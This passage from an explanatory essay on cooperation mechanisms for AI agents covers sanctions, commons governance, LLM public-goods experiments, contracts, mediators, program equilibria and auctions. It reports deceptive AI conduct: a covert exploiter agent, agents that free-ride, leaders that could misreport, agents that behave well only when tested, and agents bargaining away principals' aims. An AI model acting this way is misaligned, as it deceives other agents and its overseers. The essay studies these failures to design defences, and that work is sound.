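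Deposits avoid this problem. Each member hands over 60 units before the first round and gets them back on leaving, minus any fines. Some blockchains, including Ethereum, also take deposits, and destroy part of a participant's deposit if the participant breaks certain rules. A member that has lost its deposit must replace it before playing again, because otherwise it would have nothing to lose from further fines.

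Deposits are especially useful with AI agents. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, points out that sanctions are harder to enforce on agents that people can copy, replace or run under changing identities. He would hold an identifiable person or organisation accountable for each agent. A deposit provides some of this accountability even when nobody knows who the principal is, because the principal has already put up the money.

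But a deposit, like an entry fee, keeps out members who can't afford it. It also gives the organiser something to steal. Five deposits of 60 come to 300 units, three times what the organiser handles in a round of full contribution. States rarely trust anyone to hold a deposit large enough to matter, which is one reason treaties use trade penalties instead.

### Who pays to punish

Without an organiser, the members have to punish one another. In many experiments, a player can pay 1 unit to take 3 from someone else. At that rate, taking 6 units from a withholder costs 2. If the withholder then starts contributing, each of the other four members gains 4 units a round. Even a member that paid the whole cost would recover it in one round, but it would do better still if another member paid.

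Second-order free riding means benefiting from enforcement without contributing to it. If every member waits for another to act, nobody punishes. The problem is worse among agents that meet only once, because the punisher gets nothing in return. Whenever there is someone to punish, contributors that never punish earn more than those that do, so agents that copy more successful agents will gradually stop punishing.

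Punishment is also wasteful. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) notes that the punisher and the punished agent both lose value, and nobody receives it. If one agent gives up 2 units to remove 6 from another, the pool's members are 8 units poorer in total. Punishment is worth this loss only if it changes what agents do later.

People often punish others even at a cost to themselves. Fehr and Gächter (2000) used the standard design of four people with 20 tokens each. When the same four people stayed together for ten rounds without punishment, contributions fell to about 3 tokens by the last round. When they could pay to reduce one another's earnings, contributions rose to about 18. In a second experiment, published in 2002, no two of the 240 participants met more than once, so punishing could not benefit the punisher later, but 84% of them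 still punished someone at least once.

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) had participants choose, before each of 30 rounds, between a group that allowed punishments and rewards and one that did not. Only about a third chose the group with sanctions at first, but 93% did by the end. Many switched only after seeing that group do better, so a designer who polls members in advance may find little support for an arrangement they would later prefer.

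Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar experiment in 16 cities, with much less encouraging results. Participants could punish each other anonymously, and in some cities they often punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Researchers call this antisocial punishment. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 18.0 tokens in Boston to 5.7 in Athens. The participants were mostly students, so the results are weak evidence about whole countries, but they show that a rule that supports cooperation in one group can have almost no effect in another.

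Revenge may explain some of this, since people can strike back at those they suspect of punishing them. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) summarises experiments in which players could retaliate. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, and cooperation broke down.

Paying an enforcer out of the pot avoids second-order free riding, because every member that stays in the pool shares the cost. If the organiser deducts 5 units from the doubled pot to pay for monitoring, each member of a fully cooperative group ends with 19 units instead of 20. A member still gains 6 units by withholding, so the same fine still deters it. But the group now depends on an enforcer and needs some way to keep the enforcer honest.

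### How Valencia's farmers enforce their water rules

The farmers who irrigate the plain around Valencia, Spain, have kept their enforcers honest for centuries. Eighty-four of them met in a monastery in 1435 to approve written rules for two canals, building on older customs. Valencia was one of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's main cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990), where she looked for features that long-lived commons share.

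Farmers along a canal take turns using the water. When the water arrives, a farmer may take what the crops need, but a farmer who isn't ready has to wait for the next turn. Each farmer would like to start early and finish late. But the next in line is waiting nearby and has good reason to notice a late finish, and the farmer still irrigating will notice an early start. Monitoring takes these farmers almost no extra effort because they are already there.

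Small fines are therefore enough, since by the pool's formula a group that catches nearly every offence needs a fine only slightly larger than the gain from offending. Ostrom identified eight design principles, and Valencia illustrates how each one changes incentives.

| Principle | In Valencia | Effect on incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Only certain land has a right to water | Outsiders can't take what members save |
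| Rules that fit local conditions | Farmers with more land get more water and pay more for upkeep | Members have less reason to feel cheated and break the rules |
| A say in the rules | Farmers elect the officials who run their canal | Members can change a rule that tempts people to cheat |
| Accountable monitors | Canal guards patrol, and neighbours watch one another | Offenders expect to be caught |
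| Graduated sanctions | Minor offences bring small fines | One mistake doesn't drive a member out |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A court of farmers meets weekly, without lawyers | Innocent members can afford to contest a charge |
| Recognition by the state | Higher authorities let the court's rulings stand | Offenders can't escape by appealing to outsiders |
| Layers of organisation | Each canal runs itself, and the court links them | People close to a problem deal with it first |

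The court, the Tribunal de las Aguas, meets on Thursdays outside the cathedral, where anyone can watch. The members of each canal elect a farmer as judge. When a case concerns one canal, its judge takes no part in the verdict, which makes it harder for officials to protect friends or settle scores.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 studies of commons and found good support for the principles, but split three of them into more precise parts. Baggio and colleagues (2016) compared 69 cases and found that success depended more on combinations of principles than on any single one. Neither review can fully separate cause from effect. Researchers choose which commons to study, and a community that already gets on well may find it easier to hold meetings and hire guards.

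Failures are therefore informative. At Mawelle, in Sri Lanka, fishers took turns at the best spots, much as Valencia's farmers take turns with water. But the village didn't keep out new nets, and officials didn't enforce a limit on their number. Each new net meant a longer wait for everyone else, until each fisher's share of the catch was small, even though the rotation was still fair. Rotation didn't protect them because people could defect by adding nets, and no one was sanctioned for doing so.

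Monitoring has to cover the resource as well as the people who use it. Canada set annual limits on the cod catch off Newfoundland, but for years its scientists overestimated how many fish remained. Punishing every boat that exceeded its quota wouldn't have saved the cod, because the quotas were too high. In 1992 the government closed the fishery, and tens of thousands of people lost their jobs.

### AI agents managing a commons

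*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) tests AI agents on a similar problem in a simulation called GovSim. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, learn what the others caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the lake starts full, each agent can catch 10 tons a month indefinitely, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses. Other versions replace the lake with a pasture or a polluted river.

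A run counted as a success if the resource lasted 12 months. GPT-4o succeeded in 53% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47% and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%. Most of the 15 models never succeeded. These results are out of date, since later models do much better when all the agents cooperate.

The researchers then prompted agents to ask what would happen if everyone did the same, which lengthened survival by four months on average. The prompt also told the agents the largest catch that the resource could sustain, which many of the models were bad at calculating. Being given this number may have helped more than the moral question, so the result is weak evidence that such a prompt can replace sanctions.

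Piatti and colleagues also tested a selfish newcomer, which joined four GPT-4o agents after three months. The success rate fell from eight runs in 15 (53%) to five (33%). That is a small difference, but the average catch per agent nearly halved. The other agents' only defence was to talk, and in one run they persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

A more skilful exploiter does far more damage. Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, made one of four agents sharing a lake uncooperative from the start and gave it a plan selected partly for being persuasive and hard to detect. When all four agents cooperated, groups of both newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, survived every run. With the exploiter, GPT-5-mini groups survived only 20% of runs and GPT-4.1-mini groups survived none.

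Leadership may help sustain cooperation. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) reports that elected leaders lengthened survival by 129%. The leaders proposed a policy, but each agent still chose its own catch. Only the leader saw the true catches, and it was free to misreport them, so monitoring depended on the leader's honesty.

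Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five agents fishing in a lake write binding laws as short computer programs. The agents voted on each law after software had previewed its effects. The laws could limit catches, impose penalties, redistribute savings or remove a member. When the lake could support everyone, the group survived without starvation in 30 of 40 runs with laws, compared with 21 of 40 without. This result is promising, but after correcting for the number of comparisons, the difference could easily be due to chance.

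When the lake could not feed all five, laws barely helped, and only one run in 40 succeeded. Agents often proposed removing a member but rarely voted for it. Across all conditions, 35% of proposed catch limits passed, compared with 1.6% of proposals whose preview named someone for removal. The votes suggest that a group should decide before a crisis what would justify expelling a cheat. They don't show that AI agents would refuse to expel one, because many of the proposed removals would have sacrificed a blameless agent to save the rest.

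### Whether AI agents will punish one another

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, repeated the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues with language models. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, each copy chose whether to join a group with sanctions and then how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Members of the sanctioning group could spend a token to give another member 1 token or to take away 3.

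| Players | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93% by the end | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 14.3 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 13.7 | 0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 | 0.60 |

Like people, most of the models that answer directly preferred to join a group with sanctions. But people punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. Rewards at this rate waste nothing, since one agent gains exactly what another spends, and GPT-4o earned the most of any model without punishing at all. However, an exploiter willing to miss a few rewards can keep withholding contributions, and groups made of copies of one cooperative model contain no such exploiter.

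The reasoning models did worse, and some of their explanations gave the textbook argument for free-riding. One o1-mini agent wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff because its group could not enforce contributions. It was right about the incentive, but it had chosen to join that group. All these models are now old, and two of the reasoning models were run only once.

People also contribute more after being punished, but this effect carried over even less well to small models in experiments. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had versions of Qwen 2.5 play the same game that Herrmann and colleagues used. Punishment raises people's final contributions by about 12 tokens, but it lowered the models' by 0.25 to 2.32. Several versions punished the highest contributors most, as people do in some cities, but they showed no sign of revenge,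 since being punished in one round didn't predict punishing in the next. The largest version mostly punished low contributors. Teo's study is a working draft about one outdated family of models, so it is weak evidence about current models.

AI agents may not think of punishing one another. In the 30 discussions about rules reported in *Internal vs. External* (2026), the agents proposed penalties that an overseer or the system itself would impose, but never proposed that members pay to punish each other. That preference is reasonable because it avoids second-order free riding, but it only helps if the designer supplies an overseer.

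For now, a designer should assign enforcement to a specific body rather than expect AI agents to police one another. An automatic fine may work better than threats from other members, especially on reasoning models, which cooperated when their reputations were at stake. None of these experiments tests that directly, but *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared costly sanctions with other remedies in a market of 18 AI agents and found that a neutral mediator worked best.

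### How sanctions fail

Sanctions can fall on the innocent. If the organiser wrongly fines a contributor with probability *f*, contributing also carries a risk, and the condition becomes

(*q* − *f*) × *F* ≥ 6

If the organiser detects 10% of non-contributors and never fines contributors by mistake, a fine of 60 is enough. If it also fines 5% of contributors by mistake, the fine has to be 120, and each contributor loses an average of 6 units a round. If it mistakenly fines 8% of them, the fine has to be 300, and the average loss rises to 24 units a round, more than the 20 each contributor gets from the pool. When the rate of mistaken fines, *f*, equals the detection rate, *q*, no fine works.

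Sharing the fines among the other members recovers the money but gives them a reason to make false accusations. With a fine of 60 units, each of the other four gets 15 whenever an accusation succeeds. It is a warning sign if fines fall mostly on high contributors, or if good members leave soon after paying one. The organiser can measure its error rate by auditing accounts that it knows have contributed. Mistakes do less damage if first fines are smaller and members can appeal to someone who did not make the original decision.

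Enforcers can also be bribed. A withholder facing a fine of 60 would pay a monitor almost that much to keep quiet, which is a large bribe for someone who earns 5 units a round. This is the main weakness of Becker's argument, because raising the fine to save on monitoring also raises the bribe an offender will offer. Paying monitors a share of the fines makes bribes less attractive but makes false accusations more attractive. More frequent checks with smaller fines are often safer, particularly if different monitors check the same member without knowing who else will.

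Agents can capture a group's rules as well as its enforcers. In a controlled test, Rehm asked models to vote on versions of one law that would remove a member. When a preview of the law's effects named the member who would be removed, 8% of votes were in favour. When the removal would happen only in a later round, so that the preview showed no effect, 55% were. Showing voters the law's full program did not close the gap, even though most of them described the removal in their own words. An exploiter could use this to pass a law against a rival long before it takes effect. A preview should therefore run each proposed law through likely future situations as well as the present one.

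Finally, agents may treat a fine as a price. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Israel, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late pickups at those six roughly doubled, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently felt obliged to be on time until the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. The usual sign of this problem is steady income from fines with no fall in defection.

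Treating a fine as a price can be acceptable if the fine covers the harm. An agent that withholds its 10 units from the pool deprives the other four of 16 units in total. If it pays them 16 in compensation, they lose nothing, and an agent with an urgent use for its units may be glad to pay. But money can't restore a fishery close to collapse, and an exploiter rich enough to pay every fine could buy the right to destroy it. Where the damage would be permanent, a sanction has to end in exclusion, however much the offender is willing to pay.

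## Using contracts, mediators and verifiable commitments

Agents with no common authority to impose sanctions can sometimes bind themselves instead, by limiting their own choices before they act. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that an unconditional commitment can't overcome the Prisoner's Dilemma, but a conditional one can. An agent in the five-agent pool that promises to contribute whatever the others do makes itself easy to exploit, so it should instead commit to contributing if the others do. It can do this by signing a contract, handing its decision to a mediator, or letting the others read the program that will decide for it.

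### Contracts

An agent gains 6 by withholding 10 units from the pool, so a contract can make withholding unprofitable by requiring the agent to pay the other members more than 0.6 for each unit withheld. At a rate of 0.7, an agent that withholds all 10 units pays 7, split equally among the other four. This deters the agent as much as a fine of 7 would, and as with a fine, someone has to observe contributions and collect the money.

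The harder problem is getting everyone to sign. If the contract binds only its signers and the other four have signed, an agent gets 26 by staying out and 20 by signing. If the contract takes effect only when all five sign, an agent that refuses gets 10, because everyone then withholds. Signing gives it 20 if the others all sign and 10 if they don't, so signing is never worse than refusing. A lower threshold brings back free riding, a familiar problem with treaties. If three signatures are enough and only three agents sign, the signers get 12 each and the two outsiders get 22 each.

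Unanimity also gives every agent a veto. Each of the other four gains 10 units from the contract, so an agent that signs last could demand almost 40 for its signature. A designer can make this harder by asking all five to sign the same fixed text at the same time. Agents that keep delaying while proposing small changes in their own favour are probably holding out for a payment.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts can support any outcome that every agent prefers to an existing equilibrium. But it is also an equilibrium for every agent to reject the contract and defect, if each expects the others to reject it. In the pool, once two agents refuse to sign, neither can bring the contract into force by signing alone.

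The same researchers had language models from 2024 and 2025 draft contracts and vote on them. In a three-player version of the pool, 94% of the drafts made cooperating at least as good for a player as defecting, whatever the others did. The models found it harder to write a contract for a trust game, in which one player invests and the other decides whether to share the returns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 83% of the time and the other models between 50% and 67%. One good draft was often enough, because the models usually voted for it.

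### Why one-sided promises can fail

Agents that can't agree on a joint contract might each promise payments on their own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each agent could promise to pay the other 2.1 for cooperating. Cooperating would then be the better choice whatever the other did. If both cooperated, the payments would cancel out and each would get 3.

Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, showed that binding promises of this kind don't always lead to efficient outcomes, even when everyone has full information and making promises is free. Agents choose their promises to raise their own payoffs. Suppose the first agent withdraws its promise and makes a different one. It will pay the second agent 1.1 if it defects while the second cooperates, and 2 whenever it cooperates itself. The second agent's promise of 2.1 still stands, so the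 payoffs become:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 3.1, 2.9 | 0.1, 4.9 |
| First defects | 3.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

By promising to pay if it cooperates, the first agent makes defecting its own better choice, whatever the second agent does. The second agent then cooperates, because that gives it 1.1 instead of 1. The total falls from 6 to 5, but the first agent gets 3.9 instead of 3, so the original pair of generous promises was not an equilibrium.

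Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, examine two remedies. One is to hold a vote after the agents make their promises, with a single objection voiding them all. The agents can then plan to void everything if anyone departs from the expected promises, which would leave the first agent with 1 instead of 3.9. However, the second agent would do slightly better by accepting its 1.1 than by objecting, so it may need a reputation for refusing such offers. The researchers consider the vote unrealistic in most settings because it lets agents cancel one another's binding contracts, but an operator that writes the rules of its own platform could include it.

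The other remedy is to make promises in small steps. In one of the paper's examples, two agents each choose A or B:

| | Second picks A | Second picks B |
|---|---|---|
| First picks A | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| First picks B | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

The total payoff is highest when both agents choose B, but the second agent would lose 3, so it picks A and both get nothing. With unlimited promises, the first agent could offer the second just over 1 unit if both choose B. B would then be the second agent's best reply to B, but that agent would end up with about −2, which is worse than the 0 it gets without the offer.

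Suppose nobody can promise more than 1 unit at a time, and both agents must consent before another round of promises. The first agent promises 1 unit in each of six rounds, which brings the payoffs for both choosing B to 4 and 3. If either agent departs from the plan, they stop and both choose A. The cap protects this fallback, because one round of promises is too small to make either agent abandon A while the other keeps to it. Geffner and colleagues compare the procedure to disarmament in stages and prove that it works for almost all games. The procedure doesn't guarantee a good result, but an agent that dislikes how it is going can end it after the first small round.

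The order in which parties make promises also matters. Geffner (2026), in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, studies advisers who know more than the people they advise. An example is a technician who knows whether a repair would work but earns more by selling a replacement. The customer can promise a tip for a successful repair, and the technician can offer a guarantee.

| Who commits first | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium |
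|---|---|---|
| Adviser | No worse in total than the best fixed decision made without advice | May be inefficient |
| Person advised | Can be worse than with no promises | Always efficient |
| Both at once | Can be worse than with no promises | May be inefficient |

A designer who is worried about the worst case should let the adviser commit first, but a designer who can steer the parties towards a good equilibrium should let the customer commit first.

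### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that acts for any agent that delegates its decision. Monderer and Tennenholtz analysed such arrangements in 2009. The mediator publishes its plan in advance, so every agent knows what delegating will lead to. Suppose that the pool's mediator contributes on behalf of those who delegate if all five do, and otherwise withholds for them. An agent's payoffs are then:

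| What the other four do | Delegate | Withhold | Contribute alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four delegate | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Three delegate, one withholds | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Three delegate, one contributes alone | 14 | 14 | 8 |

Delegating is never worse than withholding, because the mediator either secures full cooperation or withholds on the agent's behalf. Nobody has to pay or collect anything. The mediator must actually control the decision, because an agent that delegates but can still move its 10 units elsewhere hasn't committed to anything.

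As with contracts, it is also an equilibrium for every agent to refuse to delegate to the mediator. Some models fail to delegate even when they should. Tewolde and colleagues found contracts and mediators more effective than repetition or reputation. But in some cases, GPT-4o recognised that delegating was the best choice and still picked at random to "stay unpredictable".

The all-or-nothing plan is also fragile. If each agent accidentally fails to delegate in 5% of rounds, cooperation breaks down in 23% of them. The mediator could prevent most of these breakdowns by contributing whenever at least four agents delegate, but an agent could then deliberately stay out and get 26 units. As a compromise, the mediator can contribute with a probability of 60% when exactly one agent is missing. Staying out then gives 10 + 0.6 × 16 = 19.6 units on average, less than the 20 from delegating, and the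 share of rounds without cooperation falls to about 10%. The agents need to be able to check that the mediator follows these odds. They also need to protect it, because anyone who takes over the mediator controls every agent that has delegated.

### Programs that read one another

An agent can commit without a third party if the others can read the program that will choose its action. Tennenholtz (2004) defined a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no agent can gain by replacing only its own. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses his example, CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies playing the Prisoner's Dilemma get 3 each. If one agent submits any other program, CliqueBot defects and that agent gets at most 1.

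CliqueBot is brittle because it defects if the other program's text differs from its own by even a space. Two developers who write the same rule in different words will get a payoff of 1 each, although both want to cooperate. A security update to one agent would end cooperation until the others installed it, so a sudden breakdown just after an update suggests that agents are comparing text rather than behaviour.

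A sturdier program, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches every proof up to a set length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit DupocBot, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

When two copies meet, each looks for proof that the other will cooperate, and the other cooperates only if its own search succeeds. It seems that both searches should fail. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, shows why they succeed. The theorem says that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. The argument goes as follows:

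1. Take the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy".
2. If a short enough proof of this statement exists, each copy's search will find it and the copy will cooperate. So if the statement is provable, it is true.
3. The proof system can work through step 2 itself, because it follows from DupocBot's code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove the statement.
5. Both searches find this proof, and both copies cooperate.

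Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that the argument still holds with a limited search, provided the limit is high enough. Unlike CliqueBot, DupocBot can cooperate with programs whose code differs from its own.

A program's default action when it finds no proof can leave it open to exploitation. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds proof that the other program will defect, while DupocBot defects unless it finds proof that the other will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues settled an open problem by proving that DupocBot always exploits CupodBot. The two programs are identical except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped, so they must take opposite actions when they meet. Since no program can exploit DupocBot, CupodBot must be the one that cooperates and gets nothing.

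Searching through every proof takes too much computation to be practical. Duclaux and colleagues worked out what the programs would do without running them, in about 159,000 lines of machine-checked mathematics, most of it written by Claude models. A few pairings remain unresolved because one program would have to prove that another's search will fail, and such a proof may take longer than the search. Two agents willing to cooperate could therefore defect because they ran out of time.

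### Simulation instead of proof

Oesterheld's alternative, published in 2019, runs the other program instead of proving something about it. If two programs simply simulated each other, neither would finish, since each simulation would start another. Oesterheld's program avoids this by occasionally cooperating without looking:

1. With a small probability, such as 5%, it cooperates immediately.
2. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it.
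3. It then copies whatever the simulated program does.

When two copies meet, the chain of simulations has a 5% chance of stopping at each level, so it ends after 19 simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, so the program that simulated it does too, and so on back to the start. Two copies therefore always cooperate. A program that always defects gets cooperation only 5% of the time and averages 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, compared with the 3 it could have earned by cooperating. The other program's code can be written differently, as only its behaviour affects the outcome.

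Larger groups need an extra step. In the pool, each program would have to simulate four others, each of those would simulate four more, and the simulations would multiply faster than a 5% chance of stopping could end them. If all the programs read from one shared list of random numbers, they stop at the same level and can reuse one another's results. A program that can tell when it is being simulated could still cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

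### Tests with language models and partial information

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can predict a program's behaviour from its code. The models read 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and judged whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but an exploiter would write code to fool its reader, and nobody had done that in these programs.

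In another experiment, pairs of agents using the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play for them. Over ten rounds, each agent revised its program after seeing the opponent's previous code, and each program could also read the current code of its opponent. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive whenever it helped. The deceivers tried hardest to exploit others but did not score much better than their opponents. The cooperative agents lost a little to both other types.

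The agents' programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first round. After that they relied mainly on the opponent's past behaviour, so the experiment tests the effect of repeated dealings at least as much as that of transparency. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated what would happen if successful types spread. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperators and a population of deceivers were both stable. In a second game, where players on a grid can take each other's coins, the score maximisers took over. Readable code did not guarantee cooperation, although results from one model playing in pairs aren't conclusive.

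Real agents will usually know less about one another than this. Duclaux and colleagues studied partial information with eight simple programs, none of them a language model. Each program received a hint about its opponent's identity and cooperated if it was confident enough that it faced a program it would cooperate with. In one set of simulations, where the required confidence was 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection when hints removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it.

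The exact threshold depends on the programs and how cautious they are, so 48% isn't a general target for designers. The abrupt change at the threshold is more informative. If real agents behave similarly, a small loss of transparency, such as one owner hiding which model it uses, could end cooperation that had seemed secure.

### When the commitment isn't what it seems

An agent could show one program and run another. Even the code it really runs may reveal little if the agent is a language model, because its behaviour depends on its prompt and on billions of weights that nobody can read like a program. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if agents can change what their programs do without changing what others see, and don't choose programs at random, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing an agent from outside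 doesn't help if it can recognise the tests and behave well only during them.

The best reply is to have a neutral host run the programs that agents submit, so that the program the others read is the one that acts. A language model can write the program, but the program makes the final move. This protects only the decisions that go through the host. For example, the host can decide who contributes to the pool but can't stop a member from stealing it afterwards.

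An exploiter might also disguise a harmful program well enough to pass inspection, but a check can deter fakes even if it misses some. Suppose each member of the pool contributes only if all the others pass a check. A fake commitment yields 26 if it passes and 10 if the others catch it, so honesty yields more once they catch more than 37.5% of fakes. Removing names and comments from a program makes it harder to mislead a reader. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner replaced every name with a meaningless string, o4-mini's accuracy was still 84%.

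Contracts have a different weakness because nobody can foresee every case. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) notes that a contract about actions may have to cover every combination of actions in every situation. The paper instead proposes transferring rewards without prescribing actions. In the pool, each agent could agree to give 15% of whatever it earns to each of the other four and keep 40%. An agent that withholds raises its own earnings by 6 but keeps only 2.4 of that. It also lowers the others' earnings by 16 in total, so it receives 2.4 less from them. The agent therefore gains nothing by withholding, and would lose if the agreed percentage were slightly higher.

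Sharing earnings also covers forms of defection that nobody thought to ban, as long as they affect what agents earn. However, an agent may hide its earnings, and one that keeps only 40% of them has less reason to work hard. A fall in a member's reported earnings while its activity stays the same is a warning sign. Principals should also limit what their agents can sign, since an agent may bargain away what its principal wanted, as two of Anthropic's agents did when they agreed to a performance contest.

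### Threats and commitment races

The power to commit helps agents make threats as well as promises. Geffner and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other:

| | Second swerves | Second goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First swerves | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| First goes straight | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The best total is 3, when the first driver swerves and the second goes straight. Suppose the first driver makes a binding promise to pay the second 20 only in that case. Swerving would then leave the first driver with −19, so it will go straight whatever happens, and the second has to swerve. The first driver gets 2 instead of 1, the total falls to 2, and the first driver never pays the 20. An auditor should therefore look closely at large promised payments that are never triggered.

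The pool is open to the same tactic. Suppose four members have bound themselves to contribute, and the fifth commits to withholding unless each of them pays it 3 units. If they pay, they end up with 17 units each and the fifth member ends up with 32. If they refuse, they get 16 each.

Because the first agent to commit gets the better deal, agents may race to do so. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that such a race could leave AI systems with rigid bargaining positions, and that irrevocable commitments may prevent them from renegotiating after a clash. Racing is often a mistake even for a selfish agent. The first driver gets 2 by committing to go straight, but −10 if the other driver commits at the same moment. If it waits, it can still get 1 by swerving. Committing is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a clash is below one in twelve, though an agent that overrates its own speed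 may race anyway.

Commitment can also prevent conflict. In the bargaining problem with plans A and B, an agent that commits first gets the plan it prefers, but the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that this also ensures the two agents coordinate. Commitment works this way only if one agent clearly moves first.

Requiring everyone's acceptance before a commitment takes effect, or capping its size, blocks most threats made inside an arrangement, but it can't stop an agent from making commitments elsewhere. Agents could refuse on principle to give in to threats, but they would have to agree on what a threat is. The fifth member of the pool could call its 3 units a fee, since the others still get 17, far more than the 10 they would have without cooperation. The others could reply that they would get 20 if everyone simply contributed. A designer can avoid most of this argument by offering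 all members one contract on equal terms at the same time and refusing to enforce side commitments.

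## Writing rules for agents whose aims and abilities are hidden

Offering every member the same contract works in the five-agent pool because the organiser knows that each gains 6 units by withholding, but designers usually know much less. Suppose the organiser could buy a monitoring tool for 30 units, which is worthwhile only if the members together value it at more than that. Members will understate the tool's value to them if the organiser charges each in proportion to the value it reports, but any member that wants the tool will exaggerate if members pay nothing.

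Mechanism design studies rules that lead self-interested agents with private information to an outcome the designer has chosen. Private information is whatever an agent knows and the designer doesn't, such as how much the agent wants something or what it can do. A rule is incentive compatible if no agent can do better by lying than by reporting honestly.

A simple example is the auction that the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, in which bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 10 to one bidder. If the highest rival bid is 7, that bidder pays 7 whether it bids 8, 10 or 50, but would miss a gain of 3 by bidding 6. If the highest rival bid is 12, the bidder could win only by paying 12 for something worth 10. Bidding 10 is therefore best whatever the others do.

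When winners pay their own bids instead, bidders bid less than their value. If two bidders each have a value that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, each bids half its value in equilibrium. The seller could ask for their values and promise to enter half of each as a bid. An honest report then produces the bid that the bidder would have chosen, so the bidder has no reason to lie.

According to the revelation principle, any result that agents can reach in equilibrium under some set of rules, they can also reach under rules that make honesty an equilibrium. Designers therefore need to search only rules of this second kind, because if none of them can produce a result, no system of bids, votes or negotiations can produce it either. But these rules may have other equilibria too, and the agents may settle on one of those instead.

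### An honest auction that false names can break

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction extends Vickrey's idea to several items. The seller accepts the combination of bids with the highest total value, and each winner pays what the other bidders lose because it took part.

Suppose a seller has two items. X values the pair at 10, Y values the pair at 8, and neither has any use for one item alone. If both bid honestly, X wins and pays 8, because Y would have had the pair without X. Y can't gain by lying, because it would have to bid more than 10 to win and would then pay 10 for a pair it values at 8.

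Now Y opens a second account and bids 9 for one item from each account. The two bids total 18, which beats X's 10. If one account dropped out, X would get the pair, worth 10. With both accounts bidding, X gets nothing and the other account gets an item it claims to value at 9. Each account therefore pays 10 − 9 = 1.

| | Honest bidding | Y bids under two names |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the pair | X | Y |
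| Total price | 8 | 2 |
| X's gain | 2 | 0 |
| Y's gain | 0 | 6 |
| Value of the pair to its winner | 10 | 8 |

The proof that honesty pays applies only when each account is a separate bidder. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara proved in 2004 that no auction for combinations of items can both prevent bidders from gaining by using false names and always allocate the items for the highest total value.

Two separate bidders can do the same by colluding. Suppose each wants one item and values it at 4. If both bid honestly, their total of 8 loses to X. If only one raises its bid to 9, it wins but pays 6 for an item worth 4. If both bid 9, each pays 1 and gains 3.

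The seller can't detect either scheme from the bids alone, since two honest bidders who valued the items at 9 each would bid the same. But if the winners pay a total of 2 when a losing bidder offered 10, the seller has good reason to check who owns the winning accounts.

Limiting each principal to one identifier would stop Y but not the colluders. Selling the items only as a pair would stop both schemes, though it wastes value when two buyers each want one item. A minimum price of 4.5 per item would also work here, because Y would have to pay 9 for a pair worth 8. X would still win and pay 9, but the items would go unsold whenever nobody valued them that highly.

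### What no set of rules can achieve

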